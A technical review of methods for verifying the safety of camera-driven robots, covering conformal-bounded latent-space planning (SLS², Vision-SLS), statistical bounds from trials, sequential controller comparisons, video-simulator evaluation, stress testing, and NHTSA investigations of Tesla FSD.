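Nath and colleagues build safety into the plan itself, whereas a safety filter checks commands after a planner has proposed them. Their method, Safe Latent Space System Level Synthesis (SLS²), builds on system level synthesis, an existing control method that computes a plan together with the corrections the robot will make when it drifts off the plan. SLS² plans several steps ahead in the latent state of a learned world model and bounds how far the robot could stray from the plan because of model error. It then keeps every latent state within that bound away from failure. It needs neither the transition model f nor the observation model o.

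### From an image to a tube of latent states

In one of the simulated tasks, two robot arms hold a rope by its ends. The encoder turns each camera image into 12 numbers. These numbers and their changes since the previous frame form a latent state s of 24 numbers. During training, the network that predicts the next latent state has to predict five steps in a row from its own outputs. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the planner without safety constraints reached 83.5% of its goals with this five-step training, but only 24.5% when training scored only single-step predictions.

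The prediction error e is the gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Errors are usually larger in some directions, so SLS² bounds them with an ellipsoid. It uses half of the calibration data to estimate an error covariance matrix Σ, which determines the ellipsoid's shape, and the other half to determine its size by conformal prediction on the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e. For example, if a latent state has two numbers, with typical errors of 0.1 and 0.02, the score is (e1/0.1)² + (e2/0.02)². If the conformal bound on the score is 9, then with the chosen probability the next error lies in an ellipse that extends 0.3 in the first direction and 0.06 in the second.

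A second ellipsoid contains 90% of the calibration states and marks the region where the planner may rely on the model. The planner has to stay inside it.

The failure classifier gives safer latent states higher scores. Conformal prediction sets the score threshold using only images that violate the constraint. With a 5% miss rate, a new violating image has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold if it is exchangeable with those images.

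If each prediction can be wrong by 0.1 and the errors add up, the robot can be up to 1.0 away from the plan after ten steps. If it corrects half of its deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2. The states the robot could reach at each step form a tube around the plan. SLS² chooses the plan and the corrections together so that the whole tube stays inside the trusted region and above the classifier's threshold. If the classifier's score changes by 3 per unit of latent state and the tube extends 0.2 to either side, the planned state must score at least 0.6 above the threshold. The robot executes the first command, takes a new image and plans again.

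### Dividing the failure allowance among the steps

The theorem behind SLS² bounds the chance that the latent state leaves the tube at any step of the plan. It divides the total failure allowance δ equally among the T steps, so a 10% allowance over 10 steps leaves 1% for each. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99 calibration examples. With exactly 99, the bound is the largest of their scores. With fewer, the ellipsoid is infinite, so no plan can be shown to be safe.

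Adding up the ten 1% allowances to get 10% is valid no matter how the errors depend on each other. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, so the 10% total is only slightly too high. If the misses tend to occur in the same runs, the true chance could be as low as 1%, and the tube is wider than it has to be. An engineer could instead record the largest error in each ten-step run and calibrate on those. A 10% allowance would then need only nine runs, but each has to be a complete run with the planner in control.

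Each ten-step plan covers only half a second, since the rope data has 20 steps per second, while an average recorded run lasts about 80 steps. At 1% per step, the allowance for 80 steps is 80%. Bringing it back to 10% would leave 0.125% per step and require at least 799 examples. Nath and colleagues have enough data, since they used 40,000 to 100,000 transitions to set the size of the ellipsoids. If the errors follow a normal distribution in 24 dimensions, the ellipsoid would become only about 8% wider, though real errors may have more extreme outliers. Safety over a whole run also requires the planner to find a new safe plan at every step, and the theorem does not show that it can.

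The experiments use looser settings than this example. The calibration used a miss rate of 10% for Reacher and Cube (a task in which an arm carries a cube) and 40% for Rope. Nath and colleagues do not state whether these rates apply to a whole plan or a single step. If they apply to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees the Rope tubes with a probability of only 60%. If they apply to a single step, the miss rates over ten steps add up to 100% for Cube and 400% for Rope, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either task.

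### Results in simulation

Each of the three tasks had one constraint. In Reacher, the second joint had to stay out of a narrow range of angles. In Cube, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres, and every run began with the cube in its grasp. In Rope, the arms had to carry the rope over a bump on the table. The tests used 35 random start and goal pairs for each task.

| Method | Reacher, safe | Cube, safe | Cube, safe and at goal | Rope, safe | Rope, safe and at goal |
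|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 94.29% | 100% | 88.57% |
| Constraint and trusted region, no tube | 100% | 30.56% | 27.78% | 69.44% | 61.11% |
| Constraint only | 100% | 25.00% | 22.22% | 77.78% | 69.44% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37.14% | 37.14% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57.15% | 57.15% |
| Unprotected planner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.29% | 54.29% |

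Latent Policy Barrier penalizes plans that move away from the states in safe demonstrations. The reachability filter follows the design that Nakamura and colleagues tested on the candy bag.

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare with SLS², because they use the same world model and classifier. On Cube, adding the tube raised the share of safe runs from less than a third to 33 out of 35. Without the tube, the trusted region made no clear difference. The tests do not show how much of the gain comes from calibration, because they did not include a planner with a fixed, hand-picked margin, which might have done as well.

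The reachability filter's poor results are harder to interpret. On Rope, it kept 13 of 35 runs safe, compared with 19 for the unprotected planner. The difference could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the filter helped. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results to its value function, which failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained this version themselves and let it intervene only when the predicted value fell to zero, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used a margin of 0.3 with their robot arm. The 0% on Cube is therefore weak evidence about such filters in general.

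The perfect scores also don't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 8%, since they come from only 35 runs. Planning is slow as well, taking 0.36 seconds per step for Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds for Rope. A simulator can be paused during planning, but a real robot running at 20 steps per second would need planning for Rope to be 13 times faster.

In the physical trial, two robot arms stretched and moved a rope towards a goal image using only camera images. The planner ran without the tubes and with no obstacle to avoid, so the trial did not test the safety method. It is evidence that the world model can guide real arms, but it did not test whether the tubes would contain a real rope's latent states.

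### From a safe tube to a safe robot

The robot may be unsafe even if the latent state stays in the tube, because a learned classifier is used to judge whether that state is safe. Calibration limits the fraction of violating images that the classifier scores as safe, on average over the violating images in the calibration set. A planner does not encounter violating images at random. Suppose the classifier scores 5% of them as safe, and all of these show the rope just touching the top of the bump. The shortest route to the goal goes over the top of the bump, so a planner looking for short routes that the classifier accepts will find this spot. Every run could then touch the bump, even though the classifier meets its 5% limit and the latent state never leaves the tube.

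No threshold can separate a safe situation from an unsafe one if the encoder maps both to the same latent state. The classifier also uses only the part of the latent state that describes the current image, not the changes since the previous frame, so it is poorly suited to constraints on speed.

The theorem also omits an error made in computing the tube. SLS² computes the tube from a linear approximation of the prediction network around the plan. The conformal bound covers the difference between the network and the observed latent states, but neither the bound nor the proof accounts for the difference between the network and its linear approximation. In the one-dimensional example, if this linearization error equals the square of the deviation from the plan, the robot could be 0.57 away from the plan after ten steps, although the computed tube reaches only 0.2. Adding a bound on the linearization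 error makes the tube safe again, but wider.

A smaller condition of the theorem is that the ellipsoid the planner computes at each planned state must contain the ellipsoid for the state the robot actually reaches. This holds automatically for Cube and Rope, where the ellipsoid is the same at every state. For Reacher, a network changes the ellipsoid's shape and size from state to state, so the condition would have to be checked.

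### When the planner changes its own error rate

The theorem's exchangeability assumption is also in doubt, because the calibration errors come from expert runs, while the bound must cover errors at states and commands that the planner chose.

A change in where the robot goes can make the error exceed its bound more often than intended, even if the world model and the obstacles stay the same. Suppose 95% of the calibration steps are in open space, where the error exceeds the bound 0.5% of the time, and 5% are near an obstacle, where it exceeds the bound 10.5% of the time. The average is the intended 1%. If the planner then spends half of its steps near the obstacle, the error exceeds the bound 5.5% of the time, and the allowance for exceeding it at least once in ten steps grows from 10% to 55%.

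Choosing among many plans can make a large model error more likely. Before computing a tube, SLS² samples between 512 and 2,048 command sequences and favours those that the world model predicts will end near the goal. Some will appear to end there only because the prediction is wrong. In an extreme case, if each of 100 candidates had an independent 1% chance of a large error, and any such error made a plan look better than all the accurate ones, the chosen plan would have a large error 63% of the time.

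Nath and colleagues respond to this problem with the trusted region and with representative data from varied starting points and goals. They describe the calibration set as held-out in the main text, but in the appendix they say it comes from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the same transitions appear in both sets, the calibration errors are too small even before the planner runs. The trusted region keeps the robot away from states unlike any in the data, but it doesn't control how often the robot visits each state inside the region. If the region includes both the open space and the obstacle's surroundings, it would not prevent the rise from 1% to 5.5%. It also restricts only states, so the planner may issue an unusual command in a familiar state.

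*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) sets a separate error bound for each region, with a correction for changes within a region. It assumes that the errors in a given state have the same distribution whatever policy brought the robot there. This assumption can fail for a latent state. For example, if the encoder leaves out a car's speed, a planner that drives faster will meet larger errors in what looks like the same state.

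Another option is to collect new calibration runs with the planner in control. The resulting bound is valid for the planner that produced those runs, but the planner behaves differently once it uses the new bound. For instance, a smaller bound lets it pass closer to obstacles, where the errors may be larger. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift and studies it in settings where other agents react to the robot. It proposes a bound that stays the same when it is recalibrated on runs in which the controller uses it.

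Other methods widen the margin each time the controller changes. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the margin grows by β times the size of the change. If the old bound is 0.20 metres, β is 2 and the new controller differs by at most 0.05, the new bound is 0.30 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset. β limits how strongly a change in commands can affect the errors. Finding it requires some knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings respond, which the verifier of an image-controlled robot lacks.

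Reweighting needs no such limit. If the planner visits the obstacle's surroundings ten times as often as the calibration runs did, each calibration error from there counts ten times. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in theory cover any data distribution in this way, including data that an agent's own choices produce. The general version takes far too much computation to use, and the paper's practical versions cover particular kinds of shift. The weights also require knowing, for every situation, how much more or less often the planner encounters it than the calibration runs did. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such quantities, especially in high-dimensional spaces, has held back practical use. They are already difficult to evaluate for a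 latent state of 24 numbers.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A robot can also adjust its error bound while it runs. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) replace the fixed miss rate α with a rate α(t) that changes after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments on stock prices, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next bound. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. A robot with a latent world model can apply this rule to its one-step predictions, because it can measure each error when the next image arrives.

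The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one that the planner influences. The rate α(t) can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the bound becomes infinite when the rate falls below 0, and then no miss can occur. The ups and downs must therefore nearly cancel, which forces the average number of misses towards the target. Gibbs and Candès prove that, after T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

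(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (T·γ)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T, which allows any miss rate for the first 200 steps. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 1 percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at 20 steps per second. A larger γ shortens this time but makes the error bound swing more between too narrow and too wide.

If the rate starts at 10%, the error can exceed the bound 23 times in a row, for more than a second, before the rule makes the bound infinite. No plan counts as safe under an infinite bound, so the robot needs a fallback. Easy stretches of road cause a different problem. After 200 successes in a row, or about ten seconds, the rate has doubled to 20%, so the car enters the next bend with a narrower bound than it started with.

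This is much weaker than the guarantee a planner needs. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that such methods guarantee coverage over the long term but not at each time step. A car could leave the road before its average coverage reaches the target. Later versions respond faster, and the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also keeps coverage close to the target over local time intervals. But coverage is still averaged over each interval, and the misses may fall in the few steps when the robot is close to an obstacle.

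### Vision-SLS and the value of known motion

An engineer who has equations for the robot's motion can avoid some of these problems. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses system level synthesis with known dynamics and a learned mapping from camera images. A large pretrained vision network turns each image into features, and a smaller network reduces these to a few numbers that approximate a linear function of the physical state. Training therefore requires the physical state for each image.

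| | SLS² | Vision-SLS |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | learned from images and commands | known equations |
| Recorded states | not needed for the world model; simulator labels for the classifier | needed for every training image |
| Safety property | learned classifier on latent states | formula in physical quantities |
| Error bound | conformal, assuming exchangeability | fitted curve, assumed to hold always |
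| Error from linearizing the motion | missing from the theorem | in the theorem, left out of the experiments |
| Tubes on a physical robot | not tested | three runs |

Vision-SLS plans in physical coordinates, so it needs no failure classifier, and a tube that avoids the furniture on the map also avoids it in the room if the error bounds hold. Its error bound depends on the robot's position. In a simulated car park, the bound was larger in a strip that the camera could hardly see, so the planner steered around it. On Cube and Rope, the SLS² ellipsoid is the same everywhere, so it does not steer the planner away from regions where errors are larger.

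The bound is a smooth curve fitted above the errors in a calibration set, with some exceptions allowed. In the car park, it covered 91.4% of 500 test images after calibration on 50 points, and 99% after calibration on 500. The theorem requires the bound to hold for every image. With 99% coverage and independent misses, a 30-step drive would stay within the bound at every step only 74% of the time. A single miss need not cause a collision, because the tube allows for the worst error at every step. But a planner that steers toward places with a small bound will also steer toward places where the fitted curve is too low.

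Leeman and colleagues include the linearization error in their theorem but drop it in the experiments, saying the tubes kept all constraints satisfied without it. Their results do not quite support this, since the simulated car violated a constraint in 12 of 750 runs (1.6%). A planner that assumed perfect perception did worse, at 6.53%. On a simulated quadrotor, neither planner violated any constraint.

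In the hardware test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office using its onboard camera. The researchers trained its perception on 1,096 images with recorded positions and computed a 60-step plan in about 6 seconds. After that, each correction needed only a few matrix multiplications, so the robot could issue commands five times per second. It stayed inside the tubes and clear of the furniture in all three runs. This kind of robot has equations of motion that fit on five lines, unlike a rope, for which nobody has usable equations.

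## Counting failures in trials and in simulators

The TurtleBot in the Vision-SLS study drove through the office three times without touching the furniture. A verifier can judge a robot by such runs alone, scoring each one as safe or failed and counting the failures. The verifier doesn't need to know the transition model f, the observation model o, or the controller, but the method's weakness is that it needs many runs.

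### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all end safely is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is unlikely if p is large, so the verifier rules out every p for which that chance is below a small number β. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = β, which gives

p ≤ 1 − β^(1/n)

With β = 5%, the bound holds with 95% confidence, because a robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing every run without a failure. For the TurtleBot's three runs, the bound is 63%.

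SLS², the planner by Nath and colleagues, completed 35 runs without a failure on both Reacher and Rope, so at 95% confidence its failure rate on either task could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or about 8.2%. On Cube, 2 of the 35 runs failed. That formula applies only when there are no failures, so the upper limit for Cube is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures in 35 runs would have a 5% chance, which is about 17%.

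Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in less than 0.1% of runs takes 2,995 runs without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is below 5%. At two minutes per run, including the time to reset the scene, that is about 100 hours. Even a robot that fails in 0.05% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. If the verifier plans in advance to tolerate one failure, the test needs about 4,740 runs. Similar arithmetic, with miles in place of runs, gives the distances that cars would have to drive on public roads to demonstrate a low failure rate.

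### How the test conditions are drawn

The bound applies to the situations from which the test runs were drawn. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumption that the starting situation of every trial is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The verifier doesn't have to know this distribution but must be able to sample from it.

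For SLS², the distribution is over random pairs of starts and goals in a simulator. Suppose the rope touches the bump for 2% of these pairs. A test of 35 pairs will then include none of them about half the time. If a factory later uses the robot mostly for those pairs, the robot will fail in most runs, even though the 8.2% bound was correct for the simulator's mix of tasks.

Repeating trials in a few situations is also different from drawing a new situation for each trial. In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues placed a carrot at a random location for each trial and decided at random whether to add other objects. In another, a robot folded a towel from five chosen starting positions, ten times each. Those 50 trials show how well the robot does from these five positions but provide little evidence about other positions.

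The count also applies only to one version of the controller, so engineers who retrain it after a failure have to start again from zero. If they restart often enough, they can get a clean record by luck. If ten successive versions each fail in 8.2% of runs, the chance that at least one of them completes 35 runs without a failure is about 40%.

### Comparing controllers without fixing the number of trials

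Engineers often want to know only which of two controllers is better. With an ordinary statistical test, they have to choose the number of trials in advance and test once. If they see no clear difference after 20 trials, then run 20 more and test again, they are more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. For normally distributed data, when the controllers are equally good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches finds a difference about 14% of the time.

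Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP that lets the engineer check the results after every trial. The engineer first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, say 200 trials per controller and 5%. Before the first trial, a program marks the success counts at each stage that would allow the engineer to stop and declare a winner. It marks as many as possible while limiting the chance of a wrong verdict by trial n to n × 0.025%, even if the two controllers are equally good. This limit reaches 5% at trial 200.

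| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per controller before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, one controller in unfamiliar and familiar conditions | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Carrot on a plate, one controller with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | none after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two controllers | 68% and 76% | none after 100 |
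| Stacking cubes in simulation, two controllers | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges cover different choices of the maximum number of trials, but this choice made little difference. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a follow-up, extends sequential testing to graded scores, which give more information per trial than pass-or-fail results.

The carrot trials show that detecting small differences between controllers takes many trials, and differences between fairly safe robots are even smaller. A standard calculation gives about 3,700 trials per controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that fails in 1% of runs and one that fails in 0.5%.

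Ranking many controllers takes even more trials, because seven controllers form 21 pairs. A simple correction gives each pair 1/21 of the permitted error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share to the undecided pairs once that pair's order is settled. This cut the number of hardware trials by up to half compared with earlier methods that give the same guarantee. Even so, 5,106 trials of seven controllers from RoboArena, a shared benchmark on real robots, separated only the two weakest from the rest. The other five, with average progress scores between 0.40 and 0.46, remained tied at 90% confidence. RoboArena's own leaderboard ranks all seven, but without any guarantee that the order is right.

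### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this bias by running the same situations in both places:

1. Simulate the controller in many situations and average the scores.
2. Pick some of these situations at random, set them up for the real robot, and score those runs too.
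3. For each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one. Add the average difference to the average from step 1.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In the 60 situations that it also faces in reality, it succeeds 75% of the time in reality and 68% in simulation. Adding the 7-point difference to the 70% gives an estimate of 77%. This estimate is right on average over random draws of situations, however biased the simulator is. The simulator's quality affects only the width of the confidence interval.

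That width depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies across situations. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is less than σ², the variance of the real scores, only if ρ is above 0.5. A simulator that matches the average success rate therefore doesn't help if it fails in different situations from the real robot.

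Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. They scored partial successes between 0 and 1. For a controller trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the hardware trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a general-purpose controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the test used only three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

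The researchers had to average many simulated runs around each real starting position to get these correlations, because a single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly. They took the extra simulated objects from a different collection, which they filtered for resemblance to the real ones. The theorem assumes that all situations come from one distribution, so its guarantee is only approximate here.

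Paired runs help much less when failures are rare. Suppose the simulated robot never fails, and the real one doesn't fail in 60 paired trials. By the zero-failure bound, the two could still disagree in up to 4.9% of situations, so the real failure rate could be that high no matter how many simulations the verifier adds. Without further assumptions about the simulator, lowering this bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs, as many real runs as the verifier would need without a simulator.

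### Learned video simulators

Engineers have to build a physics simulator by hand, with a 3D model of every object and realistic friction and lighting. A learned video simulator, by contrast, is a world model that generates camera images. The controller takes in these images and outputs its next movements, which the simulator uses to generate the next images. Unlike the state-to-image generators used in proofs, a learned video simulator needs no equations of motion.

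In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller, which reads images and written instructions and moves a two-armed robot. The fine-tuned Veo 2 generated the robot's four camera views together, as tiles of one image. Each version had 8 seconds for each of 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks, and people judged whether it succeeded. The whole study includes over 1,600 trials on real robots.

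The video simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The study reports two measures of agreement, neither of which penalizes this kind of error. The first is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the real and simulated rates lie on a rising straight line. The second is the mean maximum rank violation. Each controller's violation is the largest difference between its real success rate and that of any controller the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and the measure is the average of these violations. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real runs, and in 50%, 55% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the first two, which are 10 points apart, so the violations are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and their average is 0.067. If the simulated rates were 40%, 35% and 20%, exactly half the real ones, the correlation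 would be 1 and the mean violation 0.

Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to put a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object into the first frame, then rebuilt these scenes with real items. For the strongest controller, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would harm performance the least and an unfamiliar object to handle would harm it the most. The correlation was 0.86, but it was computed from only a handful of points. The videos also showed a cause of failure, with the robot reaching for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

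### How far the simulated results can be trusted

Several later studies, all from 2026, compared video simulators with real robots: *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues), *PlayWorld*, *Persistent Robot World Models*, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* (both 2026) used an ordinary simulator as the reference instead, so their errors don't include the difference between that simulator and reality.

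| Study | Reference | Controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | real robots | 8 | accurate order, success rates too low |
| Tseng and colleagues | real robots | 7 | correlation 0.98 on a familiar task, 0.87 on a new one |
| *PlayWorld* | real robots | several | correlation 0.88 |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | real robots | 3 | progress scores too high |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | real robots | 6 | correlation 0.98 |
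| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model* | real robots | 7 | correlation 0.61, average error 4.8 points |
| *PrimeSim* | simulator | 8 | correlation 0.99, average error 2.8 points |
| *DreamTrue* | simulator | 4 | average error 7.1 points |

A high correlation is easier to get when the controllers' real scores differ a lot. In the *AnyRank* study, a video simulator's scores for six RoboArena controllers had a correlation of only 0.05 with their real scores, which were all between 0.35 and 0.46. On a towel-folding task, the correlation was 0.89 after fine-tuning. Even then, using the simulated scores to plan the hardware trials saved only 9 of 204 trials.

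*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.98, also for six RoboArena controllers. Its simulator replays movements recorded in real runs, so the controllers never react to generated images. Recorded movements can also reveal the outcome, since a robot that has dropped a cup may reach for it again. Tseng and colleagues tested both replay and closed-loop simulation, in which the controllers do react to generated images. On the familiar task, the two methods agreed with real results about equally well. On a new task, which swapped the destinations of the objects, the correlation was 0.96 for replay and 0.87 in closed loop. All of these figures pool three success criteria for each controller, so part of the agreement may come from some criteria being easier for every controller.

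Their simulator checks its own output. The network that generates the frames can also estimate which movements would have produced them. If the estimate differs too much from the movements that the controller commanded, the simulation stops. Tseng and colleagues describe this check as an empirical indicator of reliability, not a calibrated probability of error. It also can't detect a failure in which the frames show the commanded movements correctly but get the object's response wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

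Some simulators underrate controllers and others overrate them. The simulator that *PrimeSim* was compared with underrated the three strongest controllers by 12 to 18 points. The baseline in *DreamTrue* often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, and the line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 18% for a controller whose true rate is 10%. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) treats this insensitivity to failure as a general problem. Its repair raised recall from 53% to 70% with false positives held at 10%, but this was measured on runs that were also in the training data.

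A simulator can have a small average error and still predict individual runs poorly. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model*, the simulator's average error was 4.8 points, but it reproduced only a third of the successful runs. The published percentages fit 9 successes and 96 failures in 105 runs, so a simulator that showed a failure every time would have had an average error of only 8.6 points. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best simulator's videos led to the right verdict on success or failure in 74% of cases.

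The real success rates in these comparisons are uncertain too. *PlayWorld* used 20 real runs per controller, which gives a standard error of about 11 points if the true rate is 50%. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator used for evaluation should preserve the controllers' risk profile as well as their ranking and success rates. None of these studies comes close to testing that for rare accidents. The smallest average error in the table, 2.8 points, is 28 times a failure rate of 0.1%.

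### Staging accidents in generated video

Video simulators have a clearer use in finding particular dangers. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that would be risky to set up with a real robot. They used a language model to select scenes that contained a hazard and required both the image and the instruction to recognize the safe action. The instruction also had to be ambiguous, or a person had to be within reach. They left out requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate component can refuse those without simulation.

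In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors from it. The researchers rebuilt the scenes with props and saw the same behavior in the real robot.

These two failures are therefore real, whatever the simulator's other errors. The study presents them as examples and doesn't report how often simulated dangers turned out to be real, or how often the simulation missed real ones. The simulator is also weak at modelling physical contact, which is how many injuries would happen. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Their runs last only 8 seconds, too short to show hazards that develop slowly.

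### Searching for failures

Random trials seldom produce rare failures, so engineers also search for them. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the environment and searches for conditions that make the robot fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as finding the most likely run that ends in failure. Without this requirement, the search would soon return failures too unlikely to be useful, such as a car crashing because its camera went black for a minute.

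*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies adaptive stress testing to controllers that read images. At each step, a program adds a disturbance to the image, the controller responds, and the simulator advances. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching failure through likely disturbances. The method needs no equations from the simulator, which only has to load a state, advance one step, and report whether the run has ended or failed.

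Suppose a taxiing aircraft leaves the runway once the disturbances add up to 6 units, and each disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single disturbance of 6 has a relative likelihood of e^(−18), while six disturbances of 1 in a row have e^(−3), which is about 3 million times higher. The search therefore looks for a slight, steady error that nobody would notice in any one frame. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies a related search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances, to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) instead uses simulator images to estimate all starting states that lead to failure, then looks for scenarios these failures have in common.

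Adaptive stress testing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Importance sampling does both, by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a car crashes if its obstacle detector misses four frames in a row, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.1. The crash probability is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, so ordinary simulation produces about one crash in 10,000 runs. If the simulator raises the probability of a miss to 0.5, about one run in 16 ends in a crash. Weighting each crash by (0.1/0.5)^4 = 0.0016 then gives an average of 0.0016/16 = 0.0001, the original crash probability.

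In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) used this method to test an automatic braking system with a camera-based obstacle detector. Simulated images are less realistic than real ones, so they replaced the detector with a model of its errors, and adapted the sampling to the state of the car. They obtained accurate failure probabilities from a practical number of simulations, but only for a car whose detector makes errors the way the model does. In the example above, if low sun blinded the detector for four frames whenever it missed one, the crash probability would be 0.1, a thousand times higher, even though the detector would still miss the same share of first frames.

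### From the simulator back to the robot

A failure found in a simulator may be an artifact of the simulation, such as one caused by an object that appears from nowhere. Retraining the controller to avoid such a failure could make the real robot perform worse, so engineers first have to reproduce the failure on the real robot, with props or at low speed if the situation is dangerous.

Finding no failure in a simulator is limited evidence of safety, because the search may have missed a failure that the simulator could produce, and the simulator may be unable to produce the failures that matter. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searches for failures of a target system with the help of a proxy that takes fewer resources to test. Some of the failures it found occur in both systems, but others occur only in the target, so searching the proxy alone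 would have missed them.

The zero-failure bound doesn't help here either, because it requires runs drawn at random from the conditions of use, while a search chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones. A verifier who has searched 100,000 simulated runs without finding a crash can't enter n = 100,000 into the formula, even to bound the crash rate of the simulated robot.

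## The record of camera-driven cars on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. Millions of cars have it, so it is used in far more situations than any test could stage. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras to see the road. In early 2024, Tesla switched city driving to a single neural network that turns images into commands, so crash records that start earlier also cover older designs.

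The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has three open investigations related to how Tesla's cars drive themselves. Only the first concerns what the cameras can see.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Incidents | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in reduced visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 6 more incidents under analysis | engineering analysis since March 2026 |
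| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 58 at first, 80 by December 2025 | preliminary evaluation |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | about 1,000 | 4 reports, no crashes | petition under review |

### Does the car notice that it cannot see?

Glare can wash out an image so completely that the road looks the same with or without a stopped car on it. The car can still detect that the image is poor and warn the driver, as Tesla's degradation detection system is meant to do. This system resembles the detectors that flag unfamiliar images on robot arms, with the driver as the fallback.

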